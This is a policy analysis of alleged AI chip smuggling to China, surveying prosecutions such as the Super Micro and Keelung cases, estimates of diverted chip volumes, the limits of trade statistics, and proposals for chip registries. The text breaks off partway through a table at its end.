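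In August 2025, the compliance team counted 2,107 servers at Company-1's storage sites. Prosecutors allege that the team was looking at non-working replicas that the conspirators had put there after shipping the real servers to China. According to EconoTimes, the indictment also alleges that one auditor was away at the time, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia.

Some of the same dummies allegedly went back on display that December for an end-use check, a government visit to confirm that goods are with their declared user. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing the dummies, using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial number stickers so that they could move the labels and stickers. Prosecutors say Sun then answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. Both checks apparently relied on labels and appearance. Inspectors who can't switch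 a machine on may have trouble telling a dummy from a real one.

An earlier internal investigation at Super Micro had also found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to get around export controls. Board member Susie Giordano led it in 2024, after the accounting firm EY resigned as the company's auditor, and it examined 11 export transactions. Fortune (2026) points out that the alleged scheme was already under way by then, going by the dates in the court records. The sample was small, and false end-user papers could have made a diverted order look ordinary even if Giordano had picked one. A second internal investigation, which independent directors ran after the indictment, again cleared the company's management.

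Sun at first pleaded not guilty, but he changed his plea on October 8, 2026, according to the court docket cited in Freifeld's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). He pleaded guilty to four counts. *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (China Economic Review, 2026) lists them as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods out of the country, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. His plea agreement requires him to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask, and his sentencing is set for September 2027.

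Sun's plea makes it much harder to argue that there was no scheme, but he is a witness awaiting sentencing and has reason to help the prosecution. Liaw pleaded not guilty, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling*, and is free on a $5 million bond. His trial was due to begin in November 2026, but his next court date is now in May 2027. Chang remains at large, and prosecutors say he lives in Taiwan.

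The case grew again on December 8, 2026, when the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against Shuwei "Sam" Shao for conspiring with Liaw, Chang and others, partly on behalf of a company called Megaspeed and its customers. Political Wire's *U.S. Says a Chinese CEO Diverted Nvidia Chips* (2026), quoting the Associated Press, describes Shao as a Chinese electronics executive and Megaspeed as a Singapore-based cloud computing company. If prosecutors are right, some of the demand came through a cloud provider, which would normally have a good reason to buy thousands of AI servers.

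Moving all server plants to the US would not have prevented the alleged diversion. Super Micro did the final assembly of the $510 million batch in the United States, and the servers' stop in Taiwan was at the company's own facilities. Super Micro lost control of the servers when it delivered them to Company-1.

The case also weakens the argument that chips are easy to track while a few large companies hold them. A large company can keep good records and still have senior managers who want a sale to go through. If the allegations are true, Super Micro's compliance department was working against two of the company's executives, one of whom sat on the board.

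### The Keelung indictment

Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, allege that an Nvidia insider was involved as well. On August 24, 2026, they charged nine people over the sale of Super Micro servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips to buyers in China. The defendants include a distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office, two sales managers at Super Micro's Taiwan branch and the chief executive of Albatron Technology, a Super Micro distributor, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026). The Next Web's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026) calls this the first known criminal case against an Nvidia employee over AI chip smuggling. Prosecutors want a five-year sentence for the Nvidia manager.

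The supposed user was a company called Flying Tiger. Nvidia's sales of high-end servers go through a review, and any order for more than eight requires staff to visit the customer's site, according to a prosecution document described in ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China*. To satisfy this rule, the defendants allegedly made it appear that Flying Tiger had enough room for the servers at a Taiwanese data center, according to Notebookcheck. Employees of Nvidia and Super Micro reportedly took part in an inspection there, and the Nvidia manager told the company's executives that the inspection was complete. Super Micro then agreed to sell Flying Tiger 130 servers and delivered them in three batches.

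Prosecutors say 74 of the 130 reached China through Japan and Indonesia. The case had become public in May, when a court ordered three men detained who were suspected of forging documents to smuggle servers into Hong Kong and possibly onward, according to Focus Taiwan's *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong*. Eight of the nine defendants are charged with breach of trust and forgery, according to AFP (2026). Both are ordinary Taiwanese offenses rather than breaches of American export rules.

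According to published accounts of the indictment, the deception happened at the sale of the Super Micro servers. An order of 130 servers was 16 times the size that triggered a site visit. The visit took place, but one of the people vouching for it was allegedly part of the scheme. All of this happened in Taiwan, where the chip industry is most concentrated, before the servers had crossed any border on their way to China. The accounts do not include the location where Super Micro built the servers.

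### The Tampa and Houston cases

Several of the American cases began with a buyer inside the United States. Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, never took part in a real estate transaction, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Prosecutors allege that its owners, Ho and Li, used it as a front between September 2023 and November 2025 to buy Nvidia GPUs for customers in China. Prosecutors also charged Raymond, who owned an Alabama electronics company that supplied some of the GPUs, and Chen.

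According to the indictment, as summarized by Fortune (2025), the group found Chinese customers first and then placed orders through Janford and another American company. It sent 400 A100 GPUs to China through Malaysia and Thailand in two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped a third and a fourth shipment. The A100 is an old model compared with the chips in the other cases, and Nvidia has since released several faster generations.

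In a Houston case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025. Because that total includes attempts, the value of the chips that reached China may have been lower.

Hsu's network bought the GPUs through straw purchasers, people or companies that pose as the buyer on someone else's behalf, and claimed the goods were going to approved destinations. Workers at an American warehouse then allegedly replaced Nvidia's markings with labels for a nonexistent brand, SANDKYAN. The shipping papers classed the GPUs as generic computer parts, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025).

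Two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, have pleaded not guilty, The Wire China reported. Prosecutors accuse both men of conspiring with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company, and accuse Yuan of helping to organize sham inspections to mislead American officials. The Wire China also reported that the Justice Department announced the case the same day the government said it would allow sales of the H200 to China. Many of the smuggled chips were H200s.

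The Houston chips were relabeled with printed labels in a warehouse in the United States, so that step required no foreign plant or reseller. The domestic location helped investigators, who seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

### Earthmade and the Los Angeles case

On October 1, 2026, agents near Los Angeles arrested Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer, in the largest case against a small dealer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) accuses him of using false paperwork and sending servers to China through third countries. An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of the technology to the Chinese government.

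*Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that the indictment covers 2023 and 2024. According to the article, EarthMade bought the servers, listed permitted users and destinations in its documents, and shipped the servers through Malaysia and Singapore. In one transaction, Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each. At that price, $300 million would buy just over 1,000 servers, which would fit in one modest data center.

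EarthMade also received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. A shipping company has no obvious reason to pay for AI servers. Anyone who compared EarthMade's bank records with the users named in its export papers would have had grounds for suspicion, but EarthMade's suppliers would presumably have seen neither.

EconoTimes describes a Los Angeles prosecution over shipments labeled for Malaysia or Singapore. It doesn't name the defendants, so this may be the EarthMade case or a separate one. The paperwork looked valid when the goods left the United States, and prosecutors said the goods could be shipped to either country without a license at the time.

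The other known transit countries were in much the same position, and ordinary buyers in Taiwan and Japan still don't need a license. The shipments were illegal because of the hidden Chinese customers, but an American customs officer who compared the stated destination with the rules would have had no reason to stop most of them.

Under the November rule, some of these buyers would have had to lie to BIS in a license application. Before, they only had to satisfy a seller who wanted the sale. Officials can now ask questions before the goods leave, but the answers may still be false, since Company-1 allegedly had false leases ready for this kind of question.

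The new exemption for American companies might also attract smugglers. Janford and EarthMade were American companies, and a similar firm could now claim to be equipping its own data center in Malaysia, so the seller would not have to wait for a license. American agents could still arrest the firm's owners, as they arrested Lui, but his arrest came about two years after the alleged smuggling.

### The Singapore fraud charges

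Singapore's case began earlier than the others. On February 27, 2025, prosecutors charged three people with fraud by false representation over server purchases. Two of them, Alan Wei Zhaolun and Aaron Woon Guo Jie, worked at the technology company Aperia Cloud Services, where Wei was chief executive. Singapore's home affairs minister said in March that the servers might contain Nvidia chips.

A fourth defendant, Jenny Lim, the chief financial officer of a related company called Aperia International, was charged in April 2026. The Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026) alleges that she conspired with Wei and Woon between November 2023 and February 2025 to deceive Dell's Singapore branch. Malay Mail (2026) reports that the alleged lie was that Aperia International would be the end user of the servers. Singapore Law Watch reports that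 the defendants are also accused of misleading Super Micro and Asus in a similar way.

In the latest known step, on July 1, 2026, the Singapore Police Force announced further fraud charges, the first charges against companies, and the seizure or freezing of more than 56 million Singapore dollars in assets (*Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges*, 2026). The investigation had covered 22 individuals and companies.

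The servers went from Singapore to Malaysia. Prosecutors don't have to prove where they went next, because the fraud charges concern what the buyers told the suppliers. This makes the case easier to bring but less informative about smuggling. A conviction would establish that Aperia lied about being the end user, but it might not establish whether any of the chips reached China.

### Where sellers lost control

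| Case and legal status | Place of assembly | Countries crossed | False statement | Where the seller lost control | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro: Sun pleaded guilty, Liaw pleaded not guilty | Often the United States | United States, Taiwan, a Southeast Asian country, China | Company-1 would use the servers | On delivery to Company-1 | Commerce Department investigation, according to Blockport |
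| Keelung: alleged | Not reported | Taiwan, Japan, Indonesia, China | Flying Tiger would run the servers in Taiwan | On delivery to Flying Tiger | First trigger not reported; detentions over forged documents in May 2026 |
| Tampa: alleged | Not reported | United States, Malaysia, Thailand, China | Janford was the real buyer | On sale to the front company or its suppliers | First trigger not reported; officers stopped two later shipments |
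| Houston: Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty, Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty | Not reported | United States, China; transit countries not reported | Generic parts for approved destinations | On sale to straw purchasers | First trigger not reported; federal investigation and seizures |
| EarthMade: alleged | Not reported | United States, Malaysia, Singapore, China | Permitted users and destinations | On sale to EarthMade | First trigger not reported; FBI investigation |
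| Singapore: charges pending at last report | Not reported | Singapore, Malaysia; later route not established | An Aperia company would be the end user | On delivery to the buyer | First trigger not reported; police investigation |

In all six cases, the seller lost control of the chips after selling them to someone who lied about the user or the destination. None of the allegations involves chips disappearing from an assembly plant. Most public accounts omit the place of assembly, probably because prosecutors didn't need it to prove their cases. In the one case where it is clear, much of the assembly took place in the United States.

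The six cases are enough evidence to reject the idea that dispersed plants are the main source of diverted chips, but not to rule them out as a source. If half of all diversion began with a leak from a plant, the chance of picking six cases at random and finding no such leak would be less than 2%. The chance would be about 9% if plants accounted for a third of diversion and 53% if they accounted for a tenth, so six cases provide very little evidence about whether plants account for a share that small.

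The calculation also treats the six cases as independent, which they aren't. Super Micro's servers appear in at least three of them. The company's sales practices may have been unusually weak, or its servers may have been unusually popular with smugglers. Either would make the cases less varied than they look.

Foreign middlemen and transit countries helped the smugglers by providing believable destinations that needed no license, and places to repack goods and set up dummy servers away from American officials. But the Houston network allegedly relabeled goods in American warehouses, and the buyers in the Tampa and EarthMade cases were registered in the United States. In four of the six cases, at least some of the goods were shipped from the United States. Having fewer resellers abroad would have made these schemes harder, but a smuggler needs only one company that will lie about the customer.

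The rules did well on the test of coverage, but not on detection or response. American law covered both the Keelung servers and the chips in the American cases, wherever they went. Detection was slow. The $510 million batch left for China in the spring of 2025, and prosecutors filed charges ten months later. EarthMade received its last listed payment from the Malaysian shippers in October 2024, almost two years before Lui's arrest, which is long enough to train many models on a server.

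Recovering the goods was harder still. Officers stopped two shipments in the Tampa case and made seizures in Houston, where the goods were passing through American warehouses. In the Super Micro case, two of Sun's bank accounts have reportedly been frozen, but the Justice Department's description of the original charges doesn't mention any servers brought back from China. Once a server has been delivered there, the authorities are mostly limited to pursuing people and money.

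### Which cases reach a court

Prosecuted cases are a poor sample of all smuggling. American prosecutors look for American companies, citizens, banks or exports, since these make it easier to get evidence and arrest someone. A dealer who bought servers from a plant in Thailand, paid through a bank in Hong Kong and never dealt with an American would be much less likely to appear in an indictment. Dispersed assembly could matter more in deals like that than in any of the six cases.

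The choice of charges also biases the sample. Fraud requires a false statement and forgery requires a false document, so a list of fraud and forgery cases will always include many false buyers. If a worker at a server plant stole a pallet of GPUs, local police might treat it as theft, and the case would not reach anyone compiling export control cases. If plants accounted for a third of diversion, but a leak from a plant was half as likely as a false sale to end in this kind of prosecution, the chance of finding no plant leaks in six cases would rise from 9% to 26%.

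Careless smugglers are also easier to catch, so the documented cases may overrepresent them. A company with "Realtor" in its name bought data center GPUs, the men with the hair dryer worked in front of surveillance cameras, and the Super Micro defendants left messages about order sizes and delivery addresses in China. Smugglers who chose a more plausible front and wrote less down may still be operating. They could be using better versions of the same trick or methods that investigators haven't seen.

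The documented cases lag behind the latest hardware because an investigation takes a year or more. They mainly involve A100s, H100s, H200s, B200s and B300s, sold as loose GPUs or in individual servers. None of the accounts mentions a full rack such as the GB200 NVL72, and most of the growth in Mexican server exports came in 2025 and 2026, so the cases provide little evidence about the newest assembly plants. A cabled rack is much harder to hide in an unmarked box, but smugglers could take one apart, and the boards would still be worth a great deal.

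Evidence from outside the courts is thin but consistent with the court cases. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) describes a server found in Shanghai at the end of November. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built it, said it had shipped the server to Malaysia. A manufacturer has an interest in saying that the problem started after delivery, so this is weaker evidence than a guilty plea. If Gigabyte is right, the server left its plant in an ordinary sale and was diverted somewhere between a customer in Malaysia and Shanghai.

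## How many chips are diverted, and what trade records can show

Court cases cover only the diversion that investigators found, so any total has to include an estimate of what they missed. The published central estimates for 2024 and 2025 combined are fairly close, at roughly 380,000 to 470,000 chips sent to China. Their closeness is only limited evidence that they are accurate, because the later estimates reuse parts of the earlier ones and each has a very wide uncertainty range.

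### Counting sellers and counting cases

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. CNAS multiplied the number of Chinese sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. Reporters had counted between 70 and 100 sellers but had spoken to only a few dozen. The number of chips per seller is even less certain and could plausibly be anywhere from about 200 to 12,000 a year.

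As a check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' claims about their stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023 and 2024. The think tank called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Dealers can advertise chips they don't have or chips that another dealer has also listed.

The *Financial Times* instead used sales contracts, company documents and people with direct knowledge to estimate that $1 billion of smuggled Nvidia chips were sold in China in three months of 2025, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. That is probably about 24,000 chips at black market prices. Nobody knows what share of the market the reporters saw. Some of the same servers may appear in the Super Micro indictment, which also covers spring 2025, so adding the two figures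 could count them twice.

Newer chips are much faster than older ones, so analysts often count chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's computing speed by an H100's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* extends the CNAS figure for 2024 into 2025 and gets a two-year total of 452,000 H100-equivalents.

The most thorough estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which calculates the total in two ways. The export method adds up the chips in indictments and press investigations, discounts them for false allegations and failed deliveries, and scales up the result to account for undetected diversion. The resale method follows CNAS in multiplying the number of sellers in China by sales per seller, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The export method gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the resale method about 700,000, with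 a combined median of 660,000.

| Estimate | Period | AI chips (90% interval) | H100-equivalents (90% interval) | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | Sales per dealer |
| *Financial Times* | Three months of 2025 | About 24,000 | About 44,000 | Share of the market that reporters saw |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | The CNAS figure it starts from |
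| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1,593,000) | Share of diversion that anyone detects |

Counts of chips and counts of H100-equivalents are easy to mix up. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips for the two years. This is close to Epoch AI's count of chips and, by coincidence, to ChinaTalk's count of H100-equivalents.

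Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists detect about 25% of diversion, with a range from 10% to 80%. (A note in the same report gives the upper end as 60%.) For a given set of known cases, a 10% detection rate implies eight times as much total diversion as an 80% rate. The 25% figure is based on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and there is no reason to expect GPU diversion to be as easy to detect as either.

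Two cases make up most of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the allegations that Epoch AI lists. The Super Micro case accounts for about 141,000, and Megaspeed, the Singapore-based cloud company, for another 111,000. The Megaspeed figure comes largely from an audit. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, and that Nvidia found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

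If Nvidia is right, the known total falls by almost two-fifths. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China. But Grunewald cites a newer report in The Information that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips to China. The report is based on two people who know her. Those shipments, from one network, would equal about half of Epoch AI's central count, though they may include some of the chips missing from the audit.

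### How large the total is

Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips provided about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 and roughly a third of China's. That is three times the 220,000 H100-equivalents that China had imported legally as H20s, the weaker chips Nvidia designed to comply with earlier controls. At the low end of Epoch's range, smuggled chips would supply about a fifth of China's AI computing power, and at the high end more than half.

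China's total computing power is uncertain too. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the country's share of AI computing power since 2022 at about 10%, including chips made in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found a share of about 15%, but its data covered only 10 to 20% of world capacity. If 15% were right, smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of China's total instead of a third. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the figures for verified Chinese systems as a lower bound.

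Grunewald's estimate that "almost half" of China's AI computing power is smuggled or remote counts more than diverted chips. It also includes chips in other countries that Chinese companies rent over the internet, a practice that has generally been legal.

Diversion can't be measured by subtracting the chips with known owners from the number produced, because the error in that calculation is too large. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected a mistake in its ownership data that had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. That correction was larger than Epoch AI's central estimate of all the chips smuggled into China.

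### What customs records contain

Exporters and importers classify goods under the Harmonized System, a set of six-digit product codes that most countries share. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* follows code 854231, which covers processors and controllers of every kind. World imports under that code were worth $304 billion in 2023. World Trade Atlas, which groups codes for chips with codes for computers in its analysis, warns that these codes can't separate GPUs from ordinary chips and PCs.

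Countries can add digits to the trade codes for their own purposes, and the United States uses ten-digit codes. But *Trade in AI-Related Products* (Waugh, 2026) still had to use a language model to judge which codes cover goods used to build and run AI infrastructure. The resulting group made up 23% of American imports in 2025, so it is useful for studying the AI boom but far too broad for finding smuggled GPUs.

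The codes also depend on exporters declaring their goods honestly. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 servers containing AI chips, worth 16.7 million Singapore dollars. The exporter had declared them as "computer components," according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes another seizure, announced in October, of servers declared as electric components. If officers had missed these shipments, Malaysia's statistics would not have recorded them as server exports.

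Records of individual shipments sometimes name the chip. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used such records to find 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, or just over 1% of the total the *Financial Times* reported for three months. AEOW/INPACT (2025) found six shipments, worth $642,060 in total. Presumably few smugglers name the chip on customs forms, so these records probably miss most smuggled shipments.

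American officials have better data. Avellar and Grunewald explain that exporters file shipment details electronically before goods leave the United States. BIS, customs officers and the Census Bureau can see these filings, but the public can't. The filings cover exports from the United States, so the authorities do lose some data when assembly is dispersed. For example, a server that Super Micro builds in California and ships to Asia leaves a record in the American system, but one that it builds in Malaysia and sells to a buyer in Thailand may not.

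### When two countries' figures disagree

Trade between two countries should appear in both countries' statistics, as exports in one and imports in the other. Analysts call the paired figures mirror statistics. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

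Smuggling would explain the $3.2 billion gap well. China doesn't ban the sale of these chips, so the importer can describe them honestly, while the exporter has a reason to lie to Malaysian customs. Epoch AI's figures for the Super Micro case imply a price of about $31,000 per chip. If the gap consisted entirely of AI servers, it would represent roughly 100,000 chips at that price, a little over a fifth of Epoch AI's central count.

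But mirror statistics often disagree for innocent reasons. Import values usually include freight and insurance, though these couldn't explain the difference between $0.6 billion and $3.8 billion. The rules for naming the partner country are a more serious problem. Statistical offices generally list imports by the country where the goods were made and exports by the country they are going to. Suppose a Malaysian plant builds an ordinary server without AI chips and sells it to a dealer in Hong Kong, who sells it on to Shanghai. Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong and China records an import from Malaysia, so their figures for trade with each other differ even though everyone reported truthfully.

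The same rules can hide smuggling. If a server built in the United States passes through Malaysia and the Chinese importer correctly declares where it was made, it won't appear among China's imports from Malaysia. The gap could therefore overstate or understate diversion through Malaysia. More server plants in Malaysia would make the gap harder to interpret, because more lawful trade would follow the route in the Hong Kong example.

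### Billed in Singapore, delivered elsewhere

Company accounts can mislead in a similar way. In its annual report for the year to January 2025, Nvidia assigned revenue to the country where the customer was billed. By that measure, Singapore accounted for 18% of revenue, or $23.7 billion of $130.5 billion. But shipments to Singapore were less than 2% of revenue, or under about $2.6 billion. Nvidia explained that customers used Singapore to centralize their invoices and almost always had the products shipped elsewhere.

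Treating the billing figure as deliveries would have placed at least $21 billion of products in the wrong country. All the chips in Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling over two years would be worth less than that, about $15 billion at $31,000 each.

Singapore's small share of shipments doesn't rule out its involvement in diversion, since 2% of Nvidia's revenue is still a lot of hardware. An invoice sent to Singapore for servers delivered to Malaysia could belong to a legitimate cloud company or a smuggler. Nvidia now assigns revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters instead, which may be neither where the customer is billed nor where the hardware is delivered.

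### One server in four sets of statistics

Dispersed assembly makes trade data harder to read even when nobody lies. In a hypothetical example, Taiwan exports the chips for an eight-GPU server to Thailand for $240,000. Thailand exports the finished boards to Taiwan for $250,000, and Taiwan exports the complete server to Singapore for $300,000. A distributor there reexports it to Indonesia at the same price.

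The statistics now contain $1.09 million of exports for one $300,000 server. The goods appear first as chips, then as computer parts, then twice as a computer, so an analyst can't simply add up the exports under one code. Smugglers use the same kind of route, and the final sale from Singapore to Indonesia would look the same in the data if the Indonesian buyer were a front for a company in China.

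Building the server in one country would remove the first two entries but not the two after assembly, where the documented diversion happened. Dispersed assembly mostly adds lawful trade, which makes diversion harder to detect.

### Whether diversion rose because assembly spread

Diversion rose while server plants were spreading. In Epoch AI's central estimates, the number of smuggled chips grew from 169,000 in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025, and their computing power tripled from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents. The Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn began building server racks in Johor, Malaysia, in 2023 and added a server-board line in 2024. TrendForce (2025) reports that Super Micro's new capacity there began shipping at the end of 2024, with output of up to 5,000 racks a month.

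But the market for AI chips was growing almost as fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If smugglers had kept a constant share of sales, their total would have risen to about 400,000 H100-equivalents. That leaves around 80,000 that market growth doesn't explain, which is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates.

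Changes in the controls could account for the rest. The United States restricted sales of the H20 in April 2025, which pushed Chinese buyers toward the black market, where chips could sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Epoch AI attributes part of the increase in smuggling to tighter controls. Officials were also looking harder for smuggling, which uncovers more cases even if the amount of smuggling stays the same. By March 2025, the United States was asking Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025).

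Trade figures can't show whether shipments to Malaysia grew because of more assembly there or more buyers. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $402 million a year later and $1.87 billion in March 2025, but the series combines machines for Malaysian data centers, machines for resale and perhaps some for Malaysian plants to finish. Tom's Hardware points out that buyers were also stocking up before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect. Comparing plant openings with Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for 2024 wouldn't help either, because Epoch assumed their timing by dividing a yearly total according to H100 production.

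A better test would hold the country of sale constant. Among servers sold to customers in Malaysia, investigators could compare those built in Malaysia with those built in Taiwan or the United States. If the plant's location made no difference, the same share of each group would end up in China. Suppose half the servers sold in Malaysia were built there, and investigators traced 20 unrelated diverted orders. If location made no difference, they would expect about ten to come from Malaysian plants, and would find 15 or more only about 2% of the time. Manufacturers know where they built each server, but investigators would have to recover enough serial numbers to use those records.

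The November 2026 license rule may provide a rougher test sooner. It restricts deliveries to most buyers in Malaysia, but the exception for manufacturers lets plants there keep working. If buyers and resellers are diverting the chips, the gap between Chinese and Malaysian server statistics should shrink even if the plants stay busy. If the chips are being diverted from the plants, much of the gap should remain. Resellers' existing stock will make the result less clear for some months, and analysts would need to check whether a similar gap was opening in countries without the new license requirement, such as the Philippines.

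## Chip registries

Trade statistics add up goods by category and value, so they can't show whether a particular chip is missing. A chip registry would track each chip by a unique number from the factory to the scrapyard, much as a vehicle registry tracks cars. The first entry is fairly easy to get right, but later entries depend on companies that may be careless or have a reason to lie.

### From first entry to scrapping

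A registry entry is useful only if its identifier stays with the chip. Printed serial numbers are a poor choice, since the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly used a hair dryer to move stickers onto dummy servers. *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, by the blogger nacicankaya, describes a better option, the Electronic Chip ID. This is an industry-standard number that manufacturers already burn into each die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. It usually encodes the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on the wafer. nacicankaya infers that TSMC very probably has such a number for every AI chip it has made, because a foundry needs them to trace manufacturing faults. This is a reasonable guess based on industry practice.

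*ohgood a coordination body for compute governance* proposes a non-profit chip register and recommends that software be able to read each chip's number, so that inspectors could query many chips remotely at low cost. But a smuggler who controls the computer might make it return numbers copied from other chips. One possible defense is a physically unclonable function, a circuit whose response depends on tiny accidental differences between chips and is therefore hard to copy. Sastry and colleagues call this idea preliminary, and Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that its security and feasibility need more research.

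Either the foundry or the packaging plant could make the first entry. The foundry would register every die, including those that later fail testing, while the packaging plant would have a shorter list of sellable processors. If both kept records, an auditor could check that every die had ended up in a registered processor or been scrapped. Nvidia's newer GPUs join two dies in one package, so the entry for each GPU would need both dies' numbers.

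From then on, each company that transfers the chip would report the new holder. The server plant would also link the GPUs' numbers to the server's, so a dealer could report the sale of one server instead of eight GPUs. The final user would declare the site where the chip will run, and automatic location checks could later keep that entry current.

If owners can retire a chip from the registry just by declaring it destroyed, they can easily make a false declaration and sell the chip without a record. The registry would need some proof of destruction, such as a recycler's certificate or the dead chip itself.

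### Who would keep the record

CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) would have BIS run the registry. Exporters would have to report their chips to get a license, which BIS would normally approve. Later owners would report any chips they resold, destroyed or lost. CNAS thought a pilot could cost less than $1 million, mostly for setting up the registry, if BIS used its existing inspectors for the checks.

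CNAS describes the registry as covering exported chips, which could be too narrow. The buyers in the Tampa and EarthMade cases bought their goods inside the United States, and the Houston network declared its GPUs as generic computer parts. A registry that recorded chips only from export onward would have had no accurate first entry for the Houston chips. To cover such cases, it would have to include domestic sales.

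*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies share a registry that tracks chips from fabrication to destruction. At a minimum, it could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Such a registry would be cheap to run and would include the four largest owners of AI computing power. But it would leave out distributors, resellers and the contract manufacturers that build servers. If Nvidia sold a batch of chips to a server builder, the registry would show the sale and that none of the four large owners had the chips, but it wouldn't identify who had them.

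*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an international body keep records of chips. The larger aim is to be able to halt dangerous AI training runs, so the plan seeks to account for every large collection of chips, wherever it is. A supply registry would collect production volumes, technical specifications and sales from chipmakers. A separate chain-of-custody record would list each chip's serial number, past and present owners, location and declared use. Keeping the two separate is sensible because the supply registry could be almost complete even if the custody record had many gaps. The international body might have no power to punish anyone, so it would pass warnings to national governments.

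The non-profit proposed in *ohgood a coordination body for compute governance* would record chip rentals as well as sales. Most registry designs leave rentals out of the ownership record because a customer who rents a chip over the internet never takes custody of it.

Manufacturers could also keep the record themselves, without a new agency. TSMC would know what it had made and Nvidia would know its direct customers, but neither would automatically learn about later sales. A manufacturer's interest in selling chips could also conflict with keeping an accurate record. In the Keelung case, prosecutors allege that an Nvidia manager vouched for a false buyer. If so, a registry that relied on Nvidia's word alone would have listed that buyer.

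### How complete the record would stay

The main argument for a registry is that it could start out complete. Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI* points out that fewer than two dozen facilities worldwide can produce advanced AI chips, and that a registry could build on practices the supply chain already has. Ansari rates registries as "near-term," meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research.

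A foundry could in principle make unregistered "ghost chips". Sastry and colleagues think this unlikely, and suggest that inspectors could detect it by putting instruments on the manufacturing equipment or looking for undeclared purchases of chipmaking materials. A registry would also omit chips made in China unless China took part. This gap would matter a great deal for a global treaty but much less for export controls, which concern chips that come from TSMC.

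Each transfer makes a chip's record less likely to be complete. If sellers report 95% of transfers, and mistakes are again independent, the chance of an unbroken record after six transfers is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. The earlier example of a sale through a reseller would involve six transfers if a second reseller were added: two between factories, then one each to the distributor, each reseller and the customer.

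| Route | Transfers | Unbroken records if sellers report 95% of transfers | If they report 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sale, one plant builds boards and servers | 2 | 90% | 98% |
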